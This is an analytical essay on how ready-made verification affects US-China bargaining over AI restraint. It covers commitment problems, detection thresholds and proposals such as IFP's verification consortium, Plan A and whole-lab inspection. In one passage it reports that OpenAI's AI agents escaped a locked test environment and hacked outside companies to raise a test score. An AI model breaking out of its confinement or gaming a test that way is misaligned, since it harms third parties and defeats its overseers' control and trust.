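# How ready-made verification affects bargaining over AI restraint between rival powers

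## Restraint deals, the bargaining range and the commitment problem

A restraint deal is an agreement between rival powers to limit the development of artificial intelligence. The rivals that matter most in 2026 are the United States and China. Their governments might both prefer such a deal to an unrestrained race and still fail to conclude one, because neither trusts the other to keep it. The usual remedy is verification, which means judging from evidence whether the other side is complying. Monitoring means collecting that evidence. Ready-made verification capacity means having the tools, trained people, procedures and institutions in place before talks begin, so that checking can start as soon as the two sides strike a deal. Its value depends on why rivals miss deals that would suit them both, a problem political scientists have studied for decades, mostly in relation to war.

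### What each side would have to do

A pause halts the advance of AI capabilities for a set time or until some condition is met. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, describes a verified version in which each side declares its compute (the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run AI models), inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and training takes place only in audited clusters. A cap limits something measurable, usually the computation in a single training run. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted one for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual steps of arithmetic) and require approval and monitoring from 10²² FLOP upward. The 10²⁴ limit is low, since by their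 figures the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had already taken about four times as much computation. The agreement would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 high-end AI chips together outside a monitored site. A duty to declare large training runs demands the least, because neither side has to stop anything, but its value depends on how well each side can detect runs the other hasn't declared. Verifying any of these deals means detecting unauthorised training and unauthorised data centres, the two violations that Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) set out to detect in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*.

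No AI restraint deal between rival powers is in force. Analysts interviewed for ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) agreed that an AI catastrophe would hurt both the United States and China, but they thought substantial cooperation was unlikely soon because both countries treat AI as a main field of economic and military competition. The September summit produced a channel for dialogue. At the November talks, President Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while President Xi called for the technology to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI announced their own slowdowns in September, but these do not bind their rivals. Such a slowdown is known in 2026 as pacing, which means deliberately slowing the automation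 of AI research without fully stopping it.

### Why a deal that suits both should exist

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argued that because war destroys lives and resources on both sides, and both know this beforehand, there should be some settlement that leaves both better off than fighting. An explanation of war therefore has to show what kept the two governments from finding or accepting that settlement, not just why war looked attractive to one of them. A race in AI raises the same puzzle as long as racing carries some risk or expense for both sides.

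In this example, whose numbers are invented and estimate nothing, the stake is worth 100 points, which stand for all the income, military strength and influence that the two powers hope to draw from advanced AI. The leader, the side ahead in capability, expects 60 points from a race, and the follower expects 40. But the leader loses 15 points by racing and the follower loses 10, through spending, neglected safety work and the risk of a disaster that hits both. The leader's outside option, what it expects without a deal, is therefore 45 points, and the follower's is 30. Racing wastes the other 25. Any deal that gives the leader between 45 and 70 points and the follower the rest is at least as good for both sides as the race, and inside those limits it is strictly better for both. This interval is the bargaining range. In Fearon's notation it runs from *p* − *c*A to *p* + *c*B, where *p* is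 side A's chance of winning the contest and the two *c*'s are each side's losses from the contest. The width of the range is the sum of those losses.

A state cannot hand over 57 per cent of a technology, so negotiators have to express a "share" in terms they can trade, such as the height of a cap, the date on which it lifts, the number of chips each side may hold, or concessions on tariffs and export controls. Fearon thought that side-payments and links to other issues make most disputes divisible in this way. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, went further and argued that even when the prize cannot be divided, there are agreements that both sides prefer to fighting, and that the difficulty is keeping to them.

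Two of the assumptions behind the bargaining range are doubtful for AI. The first is that the sides roughly agree on who would win. Suppose both are optimistic, and the leader expects 75 points from the race while the follower expects 55. Their outside options are then worth 60 and 45. These add up to 105, but there are only 100 points to divide, so no split can satisfy both. Fearon argued that rational states disagree in this way because each has private information and reasons to misrepresent it. Before the war of 1904, Japan could not have convinced Russia of its strength by announcing it, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder. AI capabilities that companies keep internal may be no easier to communicate.

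The other assumption is that leaders take the costs seriously. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose between racing towards superintelligence and pausing. In the model, a mutual moratorium is in each state's interest when the perceived cost of losing control of such a system is high enough relative to the advantage of winning. At lower perceived costs, and especially when the two states are nearly level, racing is the only stable outcome. In the illustration, leaders who put the costs of racing at 3 and 2 would have a bargaining range of only 57 to 62, so narrow that almost any disagreement over terms could end the talks.

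### Why the range can be useless

Suppose the two powers agree on a deal worth 57 to the leader and 43 to the follower, which is 12 points more than the leader would get from the race and 13 more than the follower would. The deal also creates a new opportunity for a breakout, in which one side secretly advances beyond the agreed limit while its rival holds back, to gain a lead before the rival can respond. Suppose an uncaught breakout is worth 85 to the leader or 70 to the follower, while a caught one returns both to the race, where the leader gets 45 and the follower 30. If nobody is watching, the leader can get 85 by cheating instead of 57 by complying, and the follower can get 70 instead of 43. Each would cheat and can work out that the other would too, so neither signs.

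This is a commitment problem, in which a deal that would benefit both sides fails because at least one of them would later gain by breaking it and cannot credibly promise not to. Fearon illustrated it with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than have a gunfight. They cannot secure that peace without a sheriff to enforce it. Expecting to meet again does not help, because someone who may not survive this encounter cannot credibly threaten to retaliate in the next. How closely AI resembles this depends on whether a secret lead would be permanent, which is disputed.

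Let *q* be the chance that the other side detects a breakout in time. Wasil and colleagues ask for reliable warning that arrives before the cheat has gained any meaningful advantage. The response window is the time a complying side has to detect a breakout and answer it before its position is lost. In the illustration, a breakout discovered after that window has closed counts as undetected.

A leader that cheats gets 85 with probability 1 − *q* and 45 with probability *q*, or 85 − 40*q* on average, so it keeps the deal only if its share is at least that much. A follower that cheats averages 70 − 40*q*, so it keeps the deal only if the leader's share is at most 30 + 40*q*. A deal that meets both conditions is self-enforcing, meaning that each side prefers to keep it, given the chance that the other catches and answers cheating. Such a deal exists only if 85 − 40*q* is no greater than 30 +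 40*q*, which requires *q* to be at least 55/80, or about 0.69.

| Chance of timely detection (*q*) | Least the leader must get | Most the leader can get before the follower cheats | Deals that hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 65 | 50 | none |
| 0.7 | 57 | 58 | 57 to 58 |
| 0.8 | 53 | 62 | 53 to 62 |
| 0.9 | 49 | 66 | 49 to 66 |
| 1 | 45 | 70 | 45 to 70 |

Doubling the chance of catching a cheat from 0.3 to 0.6 still leaves the negotiators with no deal they can safely sign, because it remains below the threshold of 0.69. Above that threshold, each additional 0.1 widens the range of deals that hold by eight points. Lopsided deals need the best monitoring. A deal that gives the leader 50 is worth 20 points more to the follower than racing, but it fails unless *q* reaches 0.875, because the leader gains only 5 points over racing and so risks little by cheating.

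The two sides may also differ in how easy they are to monitor. If a breakout by the leader would be detected 90% of the time and one by the follower only 50% of the time, only deals between 49 and 50 hold. These deals are better for the follower than an even-handed deal near the middle of the range, because the follower is less likely to be caught and so will comply only if the terms are good.

Verification widens the range of deals that both sides prefer to racing and would also keep, which Fearon called the "de facto" bargaining range. It doesn't change the gains from racing, so the deals that both sides prefer to racing run from 45 to 70 whatever the value of *q*. The common claim that verification "widens the bargaining range" is therefore wrong if taken literally. Fearon showed that the more a state improves its odds in war by attacking first, the narrower the de facto range becomes,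 until no peace is enforceable even though both sides still prefer some settlements to war. If the two sides' outside options add up to more than 100, as they do for the two optimists above, no deal is better than racing for both of them, even if detection is certain.

Whether a deal holds also depends on how much each side would gain from an uncaught breakout. If it brought the leader 65 and the follower 50, instead of 85 and 70, some deal would hold at any *q* of 0.375 or above, and satellites and spies might be enough. Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages often eliminate every enforceable settlement. The leaders of July 1914 held extreme views about the value of striking first, but he did not find even among them the belief that one side would always want to attack, whatever the terms. He thought it more plausible that such advantages narrow the bargaining range and make other obstacles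 to agreement worse. AI could be an exception if a secret lead of a few months proved decisive, but there is no past case to judge that by.

### When power shifts in the open

Another commitment problem involves no cheating. The balance of power shifts while the deal is in force, and the side that has gained openly uses its new strength to demand better terms. Its rival can foresee this from the start and may therefore refuse the deal.

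Powell gave this a general form. Two sides divide a stream of benefits over time, and at any moment either can lock in a payoff by fighting, which destroys part of the stream. The side that expects to grow stronger has to buy off the side that is strong today, and for that it must promise a generous share of the future. But it cannot credibly promise to accept less tomorrow than it will then be able to take. Bargaining breaks down when

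δ*M*₁(*t*+1) − *M*₁(*t*) > *B* − [*M*₁(*t*) + *M*₂(*t*)].

Side 1 is the rising side. *M*₁ and *M*₂ are the payoffs each side can lock in alone, *B* is the value of the whole stream, and δ is the discount factor, the weight the sides put on the next period. The left-hand side measures how far power shifts from one period to the next. The right-hand side is the surplus the two sides keep by not fighting.

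In the 100-point illustration, that surplus is 25. Suppose a pause would let the follower catch up by building data centres and absorbing the leader's existing discoveries, raising its outside option from 30 to 60 by the next review. Ignoring discounting, even if the follower offers the leader everything in the meantime, it cannot credibly leave the leader more than 40 points overall, because it will be able to claim 60 for itself. The leader can get 45 by racing today, so it races. If the follower's option were going to rise only to 50, it could offer the leader up to 50, and a deal would be possible. A deal becomes impossible when the follower's option would rise by more than 25 points, the amount that racing wastes.

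In such a case, Fearon stressed, the declining side fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown stronger, even if it expects no attack. German leaders in 1914 worried about the growth of Russian power, and Russia might have wanted to promise restraint in the Balkans in return for being left alone. Fearon judged that promise so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. This problem is separate from how anyone would have monitored the promise.

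Either side may worry that a pause in AI development will shift power to the other. The leader may fear that the follower will catch up, while the follower may expect the leader to come out of the pause with far more chips and greater demands. Inspectors can measure such a shift but can't stop it, though the terms of the deal might. In Fearon's model, a rising state can gain by giving away or limiting the sources of its new strength, much as European powers that won territory were expected to let their rivals take compensating gains. An AI deal could similarly limit chip stocks as well as training, or set a cap that adjusts as the balance of power changes. Either measure would also need verification.

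Powell treated hidden and open shifts in power as versions of one mechanism. A state that holds back when it could have struck first has in effect handed power to its rival, and in both versions a large, rapid shift undoes the bargain. The difference still matters for verification, because better detection directly affects the temptation to cheat in secret but affects the temptation to reopen the deal only where the deal limits the thing that is shifting.

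### What ready capacity could change

The most obvious candidate is the chance of detection, *q*. Each power can already detect some violations through national technical means, which are its own satellites, sensors and intelligence and need no access granted by the rival. Wasil and colleagues count remote sensing, energy monitoring and customs data among these methods, while inspections need the other state's consent and chip-based reporting needs agreed rules for hardware. The value of ready capacity therefore depends on the starting point. If national means alone give a *q* of 0.5, and practised inspectors with tested procedures would raise it to 0.8, a bargaining range nine points wide opens where no deal was workable before. If the inspectors raise it only to 0.6, there is still no workable deal, despite the money spent on them.

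Monitoring also takes staff and equipment, interrupts work, and exposes a state's secrets to inspectors. Suppose each side loses 10 points this way, whether or not it cheats. The leader will now sign only for 55 or more, and the follower only if the leader gets no more than 60, so at a *q* of 0.8 the workable deals shrink from 53–62 to 55–60. Once the two sides' combined loss from monitoring passes 25 points, the deal wastes more than the race does. Gan's fuller model gives a similar condition, in which a deal can last only if each country gains at least as much from it as it loses through the monitoring needed to make a breakout unattractive. Powell noted something similar about armaments, where a state may prefer to fight if the endless expense of deterring an attack exceeds what it expects to lose by removing the threat. Building verification capacity in advance may not make verification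 cheaper in total, but the development money is already spent by the time leaders compare the deal with the race, so only the running costs still count against signing.

Bargaining also depends on the delay before a deal can start. If both sides sign a pause in March but no inspector can check it until the following March, they must rely for a year on their own satellites and agents to detect violations. If that detection falls short of 0.69, the deal is not self-enforcing during the year. The two powers can take the risk, or they can agree in principle and keep racing until the inspectors are ready. Racing changes the balance between them, so terms that suited both when they agreed may suit only one a year later. Having verification capacity before the talks matters more for delay than for detection or cost. Two sides with enough time could improve detection and reduce costs after signing,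 but in a fast race they may not have that time.

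## The case for building verification before a deal is wanted

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to help prepare for a slowdown that nobody had yet agreed to. It had 1,134 signatures that day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and 1,324 five days later (Willison, 2026). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. A week before the letter, OpenAI had disclosed that its own AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to adapt,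 according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

The signatories argue that society may need more time to deal with the risks of automated AI research, that competition keeps any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow down together. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz strongly endorsed the letter, which he read as a request to prepare for later coordination and not to change the speed of development now.

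The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) points out that the signatories defined no mechanism for "pacing". The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, complained in August that they had also given no specific justification for their three main claims: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be dangerous, and that an option to pace is a good response. So the signatures show that many insiders are worried, but they are weak evidence of support for any particular deal.

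OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter. Anthropic went further than the letter's wording, saying it hoped the industry would adopt a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing as soon as possible". OpenAI's chief scientist wrote of coordinating to slow future development "as needed". Both statements were about slowing down together, and shortly before the US-China dialogue planned for September, the Center for American Progress noted that neither company had formally paused.

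### Why finer tools might allow a better deal

IFP supplied much of the reasoning it found missing, starting with the commitment problem. Each party could claim to be managing the risks of automated research while carrying on as before. Within one country, the government can probably handle this by threatening legal action, without new technology. But limits that bind only American companies may put them at a disadvantage to Chinese ones. IFP thinks a reliable international agreement today would probably require large-scale inspections or shutting down data centres.

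Shutting down a data centre stops too much, because the same site can train a new model, run experiments for the next one and serve existing models to paying customers. IFP wants pacing to affect only the first two kinds of work, and only when they become dangerous. Under its definition, experts would specify in advance which automated research activities pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move chips and researchers into safety work or into spreading existing AI more widely. Capabilities might still improve much faster than they do today. But a foreign inspector can check such a limit only with tools that show what the chips are doing, and IFP warns that without them "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing.

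On this argument, precise tools are valuable for more than catching cheats. In the 100-point illustration, racing wastes 25 points. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the only deal the two sides can check requires them to switch off data centres, and that they would lose a combined 26 points of business by doing so. Even with perfect detection, no such deal would leave both sides better off than racing. If finer tools let them stop only the dangerous work, and they lost a combined 6 points, they would have 19 points more to share than if they raced. In this case better verification widens the bargaining range itself, because it makes a less wasteful deal possible.

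IFP lists four families of tools that might do this. Meters outside the chips would record signals such as power draw, which analysts can use to infer the type of work. Security features built into the chips would support claims about how owners use the chips. Spot checks would rerun a small random sample of the computation and compare the results. A trusted AI system could inspect confidential material, report only whether it had found a breach, and then have its memory wiped. None is mature, and IFP counts barely 50 people in the world working on technical AI verification.

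### A consortium, testbeds and a contest in cheating

No organisation is currently responsible for having the verification tools ready in time. IFP proposes an AI Verification Consortium for this, led jointly by industry and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body. The consortium would decide which properties of AI work to verify and by when, pay technical teams, and advise diplomats on what the tools could support.

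Its first task would be to find hardware. A single modern AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack-scale system more than $3 million, and an ideal cluster for prototypes perhaps tens of millions. Few small research groups can afford to buy such equipment and tamper with it until it breaks, so IFP wants AI companies and cloud providers to donate machines to shared testbeds. It also recommends small prizes for well-defined problems, such as identifying a disguised workload from its power data or making cryptographic proofs efficient enough to use. ZPrize, an earlier industry competition, paid out over $4 million for faster proofs, and average speeds rose by a factor of 2.3 to 11.3, depending on the category.

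The most original proposal is a contest in which teams try to cheat on mock agreements. The teams, which might come from AI companies or national AI institutes, would each receive a small cluster drawing less than about a megawatt and run real AI work on it. They would then agree to limits, for example that the clusters may run finished models but not train new ones. The organisers would pay teams for breaking an agreement without being caught, and for proving that another team had broken one. The results would give negotiators some basis for estimating *q*, the chance of timely detection, which is otherwise mostly guesswork. They would probably overstate how well the tools work, though, because, as IFP concedes, no mock competition can reproduce what the best state intelligence services would do against a real agreement.

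The next step would be a pilot data centre to test whether the separate parts work together on advanced AI workloads at an acceptable cost. American intelligence agencies would try to defeat it. They would also improve their own means of finding foreign computing clusters, because a meter in a declared data centre can't detect an undeclared one. Those improvements would also matter if leaders wanted a deal before the finer tools existed, since the agencies would then have to do much of the checking.

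IFP mentions only in a note that other governments may trust the tools less if the US government helps to build them. IFP accepts this weakness for the sake of speed, but it matters a good deal for bargaining. A device that Washington trusts and Beijing doesn't would leave Beijing no surer that it could catch an American breakout, and few deals hold when detection is that lopsided. IFP recommends that the two governments use their AI dialogue to discuss which technologies each would accept and whether they or a third party would do the auditing. That discussion may need to come earlier in the programme than IFP suggests.

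### Preparation as an option

Advocates of building verification early argue that preparation resembles a financial option, where the buyer pays a small sum now for the right to do something later and loses only that sum if the occasion never comes. None of them claims to know that leaders will want a restraint deal. But if leaders come to agree that AI poses extreme risks and have little time to act, *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* argues that research already finished "could make all the difference".

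Let *C* be the cost of preparing verification tools, *p* the chance that leaders want a deal before the tools would have existed anyway, and *V* the benefit of having the tools at that moment. Preparation is worthwhile if *pV* is greater than *C*. If *C* were $500 million and *p* only 5 per cent (both figures are invented), *V* would have to exceed $10 billion, which is small compared with the damage a serious AI disaster could do. So supporters of early preparation can be quite doubtful about a deal and still want to start work.

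The case for building early is weaker than the calculation suggests, because *p* covers only some of the cases in which leaders want a deal. If leaders would spend two years arguing over terms anyway, engineers could build the tools in that time, and starting early would gain nothing. If leaders choose a deal that the tools don't fit, *V* is close to zero. Some people also think sophisticated tools can wait, because human inspectors could police a simple pause from the start.

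IFP tries to reduce the risk of building verification early by choosing measures that cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research turns out to be harmless. For example, companies could use the same tools to prove to one another that they had left dangerous virology data out of their training sets, without revealing the rest of the data. IFP also fears that after a serious incident the public would demand action, and an unprepared government might adopt something like the ban on AI data centres that some have already proposed. If that is right, an assessment of early verification should compare how governments would handle a crisis with good tools and with blunt ones, as well as considering what happens if there is no crisis.

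### Plan A

The most complete picture of a deal that relies on such tools comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In July 2026 it published a year-by-year scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to the announcement, *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the scenario assumes the American government makes good choices. Every other government behaves as it naturally would and tries to thwart the United States when that serves its interests.

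Under the deal, the two powers would first order chip firms to supply only licensed customers, and would send auditors to check. This is feasible because only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them. The powers would trace existing chips through sales records, and the largest data centres are too big to hide. The project estimates that this would locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The chips would then move to "whitesites", licensed data centres that the other side may audit and where monitoring equipment shows what the chips are doing. Kokotajlo, as summarised by Rodriguez and Cox, estimates that this would cost single-digit billions of dollars for the initial hardware, plus perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent of the price of each new data centre.

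That leaves 1.5 per cent of the chips unaccounted for. Under the plan, each side assumes that the other has hidden that share and is using it to train the most dangerous military AI it can. By the project's calculation, that many chips would take more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage. If so, the main contribution of chip accounting is to lengthen the response window. Suppose inspectors and spies have a 15 per cent chance each year of finding a hidden project, independently of earlier years. With one year to respond, *q* is 0.15 and no deal in the earlier illustration holds. With ten years, *q* rises to 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 0.80, and a fair range of deals hold. This result depends heavily on the ten-year estimate, and the window would shrink if a hidden project could copy better algorithms from the open ones or find its own.

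The project's members do not think the arrangement rules out cheating. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, written by one of them, gives a colleague's median estimate that a competent covert Chinese project could divert about 0.5 per cent of the world's compute. (This is a share of computing power, so it is not directly comparable with the 1.5 per cent of chips that nobody could trace.) The writer sees a risk of around 20 per cent that a covert project overtakes the deal or comes close enough to force the other side to act. A colleague estimates a chance of about 50 per cent that the deal collapses or seriously degrades within ten years, which makes breakdown the larger danger.

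The same essay offers guesses relevant to IFP's case for precision: a 95 per cent chance of a great future if ten years of Plan A go as the scenario describes, 50 per cent after ten years of crude compute caps, and 20 per cent with no slowdown. Crude caps do worse because regulators who cannot tell safety research from other AI research must restrict both. These are one person's judgements, without a testable model behind them, and 95 per cent seems very high. Still, they explain why people in this camp want finer tools even though they think a simple slowdown would probably be better than nothing.

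An early start matters because the monitoring technology would, Alexander reports, take one to two years to get ready. In the scenario, AI dominates the 2028 presidential election, and the new president must choose between racing and a deal in 2029. If engineers started only then, they would finish in 2030 or 2031, when superintelligence would otherwise be arriving or already here. With the equipment in place, both countries train stronger AI from the early 2030s under a limit that they raise together. In the mid-2030s they hold AI at roughly the level of the best human experts and use those systems for safety work until about 2040.

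The tools will also be useful only for a limited time. As chips and algorithms improve, a dangerous model that once needed a city-sized data centre may need only a university department's machines, and at that point Astral Codex Ten expects deals between distrustful powers to become impossible. Growth in the number of chips also makes checking harder. If inspectors can miss 1 per cent of chips, they could overlook 100,000 out of 10 million, but a million out of 100 million.

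### Which deal should the tools serve?

Engineers cannot build a checking device without knowing what it must check, and nobody knows what agreement leaders would sign. Amodo, a hardware firm that develops verification equipment and so has an interest in the answer, partly accepts this objection in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. Some tools can check several rules, while others are tied to a single claim, such as that a company is training a model only with agreed code and data. Amodo asks governments and companies to say which claims matter most. Until they do, it recommends "radical optionality", with many teams building complete systems around different claims.

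IFP would have its consortium ask governments and AI companies which agreements might be useful, then test those agreements in the cheating contest. This could also show negotiators which promises nobody can check before they build a treaty around them. One proposed test would allow a certain type of training only if its purpose was to make AI safer, and IFP suspects that verifying this may be impossible in principle. The AI Futures Project instead worked out one deal in detail. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that many ambitious plans prove unworkable once somebody spells them out step by step.

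Together these replies make a good case for building the equipment that almost any restraint deal would need: ways of locating chips, meters that resist tampering, and tests that distinguish training a model from running one. They are less convincing for narrow tools, which are useful only if leaders choose the one deal they fit. Using verification tools at home first might make a deal more likely. Kokotajlo now regrets that almost nothing important happens in the scenario before the agreement with China, and thinks such an agreement would be more likely if the United States had already implemented a good version of it domestically. In a post before the September dialogue, China's state broadcaster similarly demanded that Washington first prove its rules bind its own companies.

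Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, thinks Plan A solves the easier, technical problem. Two governments that fear uncontrolled AI may still disagree about who keeps the lead, who inspects sites linked to the military and how to divide the gains after a slowdown. Plan A makes the deal attractive to Beijing by giving Chinese companies access to algorithms and time to catch up, but Friedman thinks those concessions are the most likely to make it unacceptable in Washington.

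## The case that inspectors are enough and political will is missing

Friedman complained that Plan A solves the technical half of the problem and leaves the political half alone. Choussat and Khoja (2026), two researchers at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, also think politics is holding back a deal. In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, they argue that the United States and China could verify a slowdown now, without waiting for new technology, by placing human inspectors inside each other's AI companies. A plan called the Scramble appeared in September 2026, and its author holds a similar view for a different reason. He or she expects the first deal to come out of an emergency, when governments will use the methods they already trust and have no time for new ones.

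### Whole-lab inspection

Under what Choussat and Khoja call whole-lab inspection, each power's inspectors would have broad physical access to the other's leading AI companies and data centres, where they could question staff and examine the machines. They would also have read-only access to internal messages, work logs, code and records of what the chips are doing, so they would see about as much as a company's head of security does.

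Companies would have to build little of this, because they already save logs of experiments and of the jobs staff send to the chips. According to Choussat and Khoja, most also record employees' screens and keystrokes to produce training data and help with automation. Inspectors could cope with the volume by having AI agents search the logs for possible violations. Choussat and Khoja would allow either trusted outside systems or the company's own agents to do this. Using the company's own agents seems unwise, since a company that wanted to cheat would control the software searching for violations.

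The limit they care about most is on automated AI research, in which AI systems design their successors faster than people can oversee them. Inspectors would start with the jobs that use the most compute and check whether each is research into stronger capabilities. They could also restrict how long AI agents work unattended, track how much compute a company spends on running its own models internally, and prevent AI systems from starting training runs. Another possible limit is on post-training, the later stage of training that teaches a model particular skills. Inspectors would measure how much a model had improved and read the training data to see which skills it targeted. They could permit work on medicine or on resistance to misuse and block the rest.

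These are much the same fine distinctions that IFP wants new instruments to make. If people can make them by reading logs, the argument that a less wasteful deal requires better tools is much weaker.

Inspectors inside a laboratory can't see a project housed somewhere else. Like Plan A, Choussat and Khoja's scheme would therefore count chips from the producers' records. Inspectors would compare the total with the compute each side declares, and use satellite images and electricity data to look for any undeclared chips. The whole scheme depends on this search, because a cheat will choose the route where detection is least likely. In the 100-point illustration, if inspectors caught 95 per cent of breakouts inside declared laboratories but records and satellites caught only 60 per cent of those outside, *q* would in practice be 0.6, too low for any deal to hold.

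Classified military sites pose a different problem, because a country may know exactly where its rival's site is and still be unable to inspect it. Choussat and Khoja's fallback is coercion, since either country could slow the other through export controls, sabotage of suppliers or cyberattacks on training. States already treat uranium enrichment plants somewhat like this. The plants are hard to hide, and refusing to admit inspectors is itself grounds for pressure. But little of the deal would be left if the two governments were sabotaging each other's data centres.

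### The Scramble

The Scramble begins with an American president who has suddenly become very worried about superintelligence. For two to four weeks, a small group of officials makes rushed decisions, as in the Cuban missile crisis, and tries to reach an interim deal. That deal gains about three months. It might put strict requirements on data centres above a certain size and would rest mainly on executive action. Congress and other countries join later, for a durable deal with a mature verification programme.

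In the interim, nobody may pursue unconstrained recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems keep improving AI systems beyond anyone's ability to control the process. American companies would sign a voluntary "Pacing Charter" setting out what they will not do and how they will check on one another. The author thinks only a few data centres could carry out training runs large enough to violate this ban, so spies, satellites, export data and inspectors might be adequate for a while.

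The author argues that officials in an emergency will turn to intelligence services and inspections because they have used them before, and will have no time to learn whether a tamper-resistant meter really resists tampering or what a cryptographic proof of training proves. The author makes an exception for tools that agencies have already deployed and understood, and this exception matters more than the plan suggests. If familiarity decides which tools officials use, agencies should start using the promising ones years before the crisis, which is an argument for IFP's testbeds and pilot data centre.

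The author also has an economic reason for putting off the elaborate work. The verification field is still tiny, and the author, whose model is Operation Warp Speed, the American crash programme for Covid vaccines, would not be surprised if it grew a hundredfold or a thousandfold once a government committed itself. If it did, an hour spent today on cryptographic proofs would be far less useful than an hour spent on what officials will need in the first fortnight. The argument is persuasive where extra money and people speed things up. But Alexander reported that Plan A's monitoring technology would take one to two years to get ready, so the three-month interim deal would expire long before its replacement could work, unless leaders kept renewing it.

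A short deal has one advantage for the United States, the current leader. By one estimate, China is about six months behind the American frontier and would need roughly 10 to 14 months to catch up fully if the United States stopped. Three months of secret work would not close that gap, so an undetected breakout would gain China less, and Washington can tolerate fairly poor monitoring. Beijing lacks this protection because the United States is closer to recursive self-improvement, and three months of secret American work might put the United States out of reach. A Chinese negotiator could therefore reasonably ask for better monitoring than an American one needs.

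The author recommends preparing before any crisis by offering prizes for monitoring tools that are nearly ready and surveying what existing satellites, sensors and inspections could already detect and where they would fail. The author also recommends drafting the memo for the emergency meeting. It would cover the size of the American lead, what each side can expect without a deal, which conditions would end the pause, and how both sides could leave the deal without a rush to resume development. The technical work the author considers useful includes inspection protocols, tracking chips through the supply chain, and thermal monitoring. It also includes attestation, which lets a machine prove what software it is running, so the plan is not entirely low-tech.

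### What would have to be ready

Both proposals start with people and existing records, and both would use the slowdown to develop better tools. Choussat and Khoja think joint inspection could by itself support many years of delay, while the Scramble seeks a few months from cruder checks on fewer sites. Choussat and Khoja think the missing element is political will. The Scramble agrees that there is no will for a pause today, but argues that the outcome of an emergency depends largely on what already exists when it starts, "and right now, not much does".

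One gap is a lack of trained inspectors. The nearest thing to whole-lab inspection so far is at Anthropic. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September to give outside evaluators desks, access badges and the right to publish their main findings (Ough, 2026, *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?*). Six researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, now have company laptops and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams (Sizov, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, in Ukrainian). Amodei called embedded evaluators "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments". SE Gyges (2026) quotes this in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and disagrees, because METR has too few staff, has social ties to the industry, and holds only authority that Anthropic can revoke.

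A treaty could fix the last of these faults, and inspectors from Beijing would probably not be too friendly with the companies they inspected. But a treaty could not supply the inspectors quickly. Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for embedded evaluation. Inspectors for a restraint deal would have to cover several companies in two countries, and many would work in a foreign language among staff who might want to mislead them.

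The rules of access are hardly more advanced. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it. Under the rule Anthropic settled on with METR, the company cannot veto publication but can require redactions in categories fixed beforehand, including customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

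METR's experience also suggests that access can leave important questions unsettled. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) asked how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Much of the evidence had several plausible readings, and Anthropic's own researchers were as unsure as METR's. Choussat and Khoja write that spotting forbidden training runs or research "may be largely trivial" for inspectors. That is believable for a training run that occupies a whole data centre for weeks. A ban on automated research would be harder to verify, because it would raise the kind of question that METR and Anthropic could not settle even while cooperating, and rivals would have strong reasons to interpret the same logs differently.

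Chip records may be the easiest item to prepare, since each government could order producers in its jurisdiction to keep usable ones before the two reach any agreement. Draft terms exist too, at least outside government, where Scher and colleagues have written a full agreement that negotiators could cut down. The two governments themselves have agreed on much less. In September they set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). In November Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions, but neither side has explained how that will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

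*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers, is more cautious than either proposal. It concludes that finding arrangements both countries would accept still requires research, testing and discussion with the relevant authorities and companies.

### Would either government let the inspectors in?

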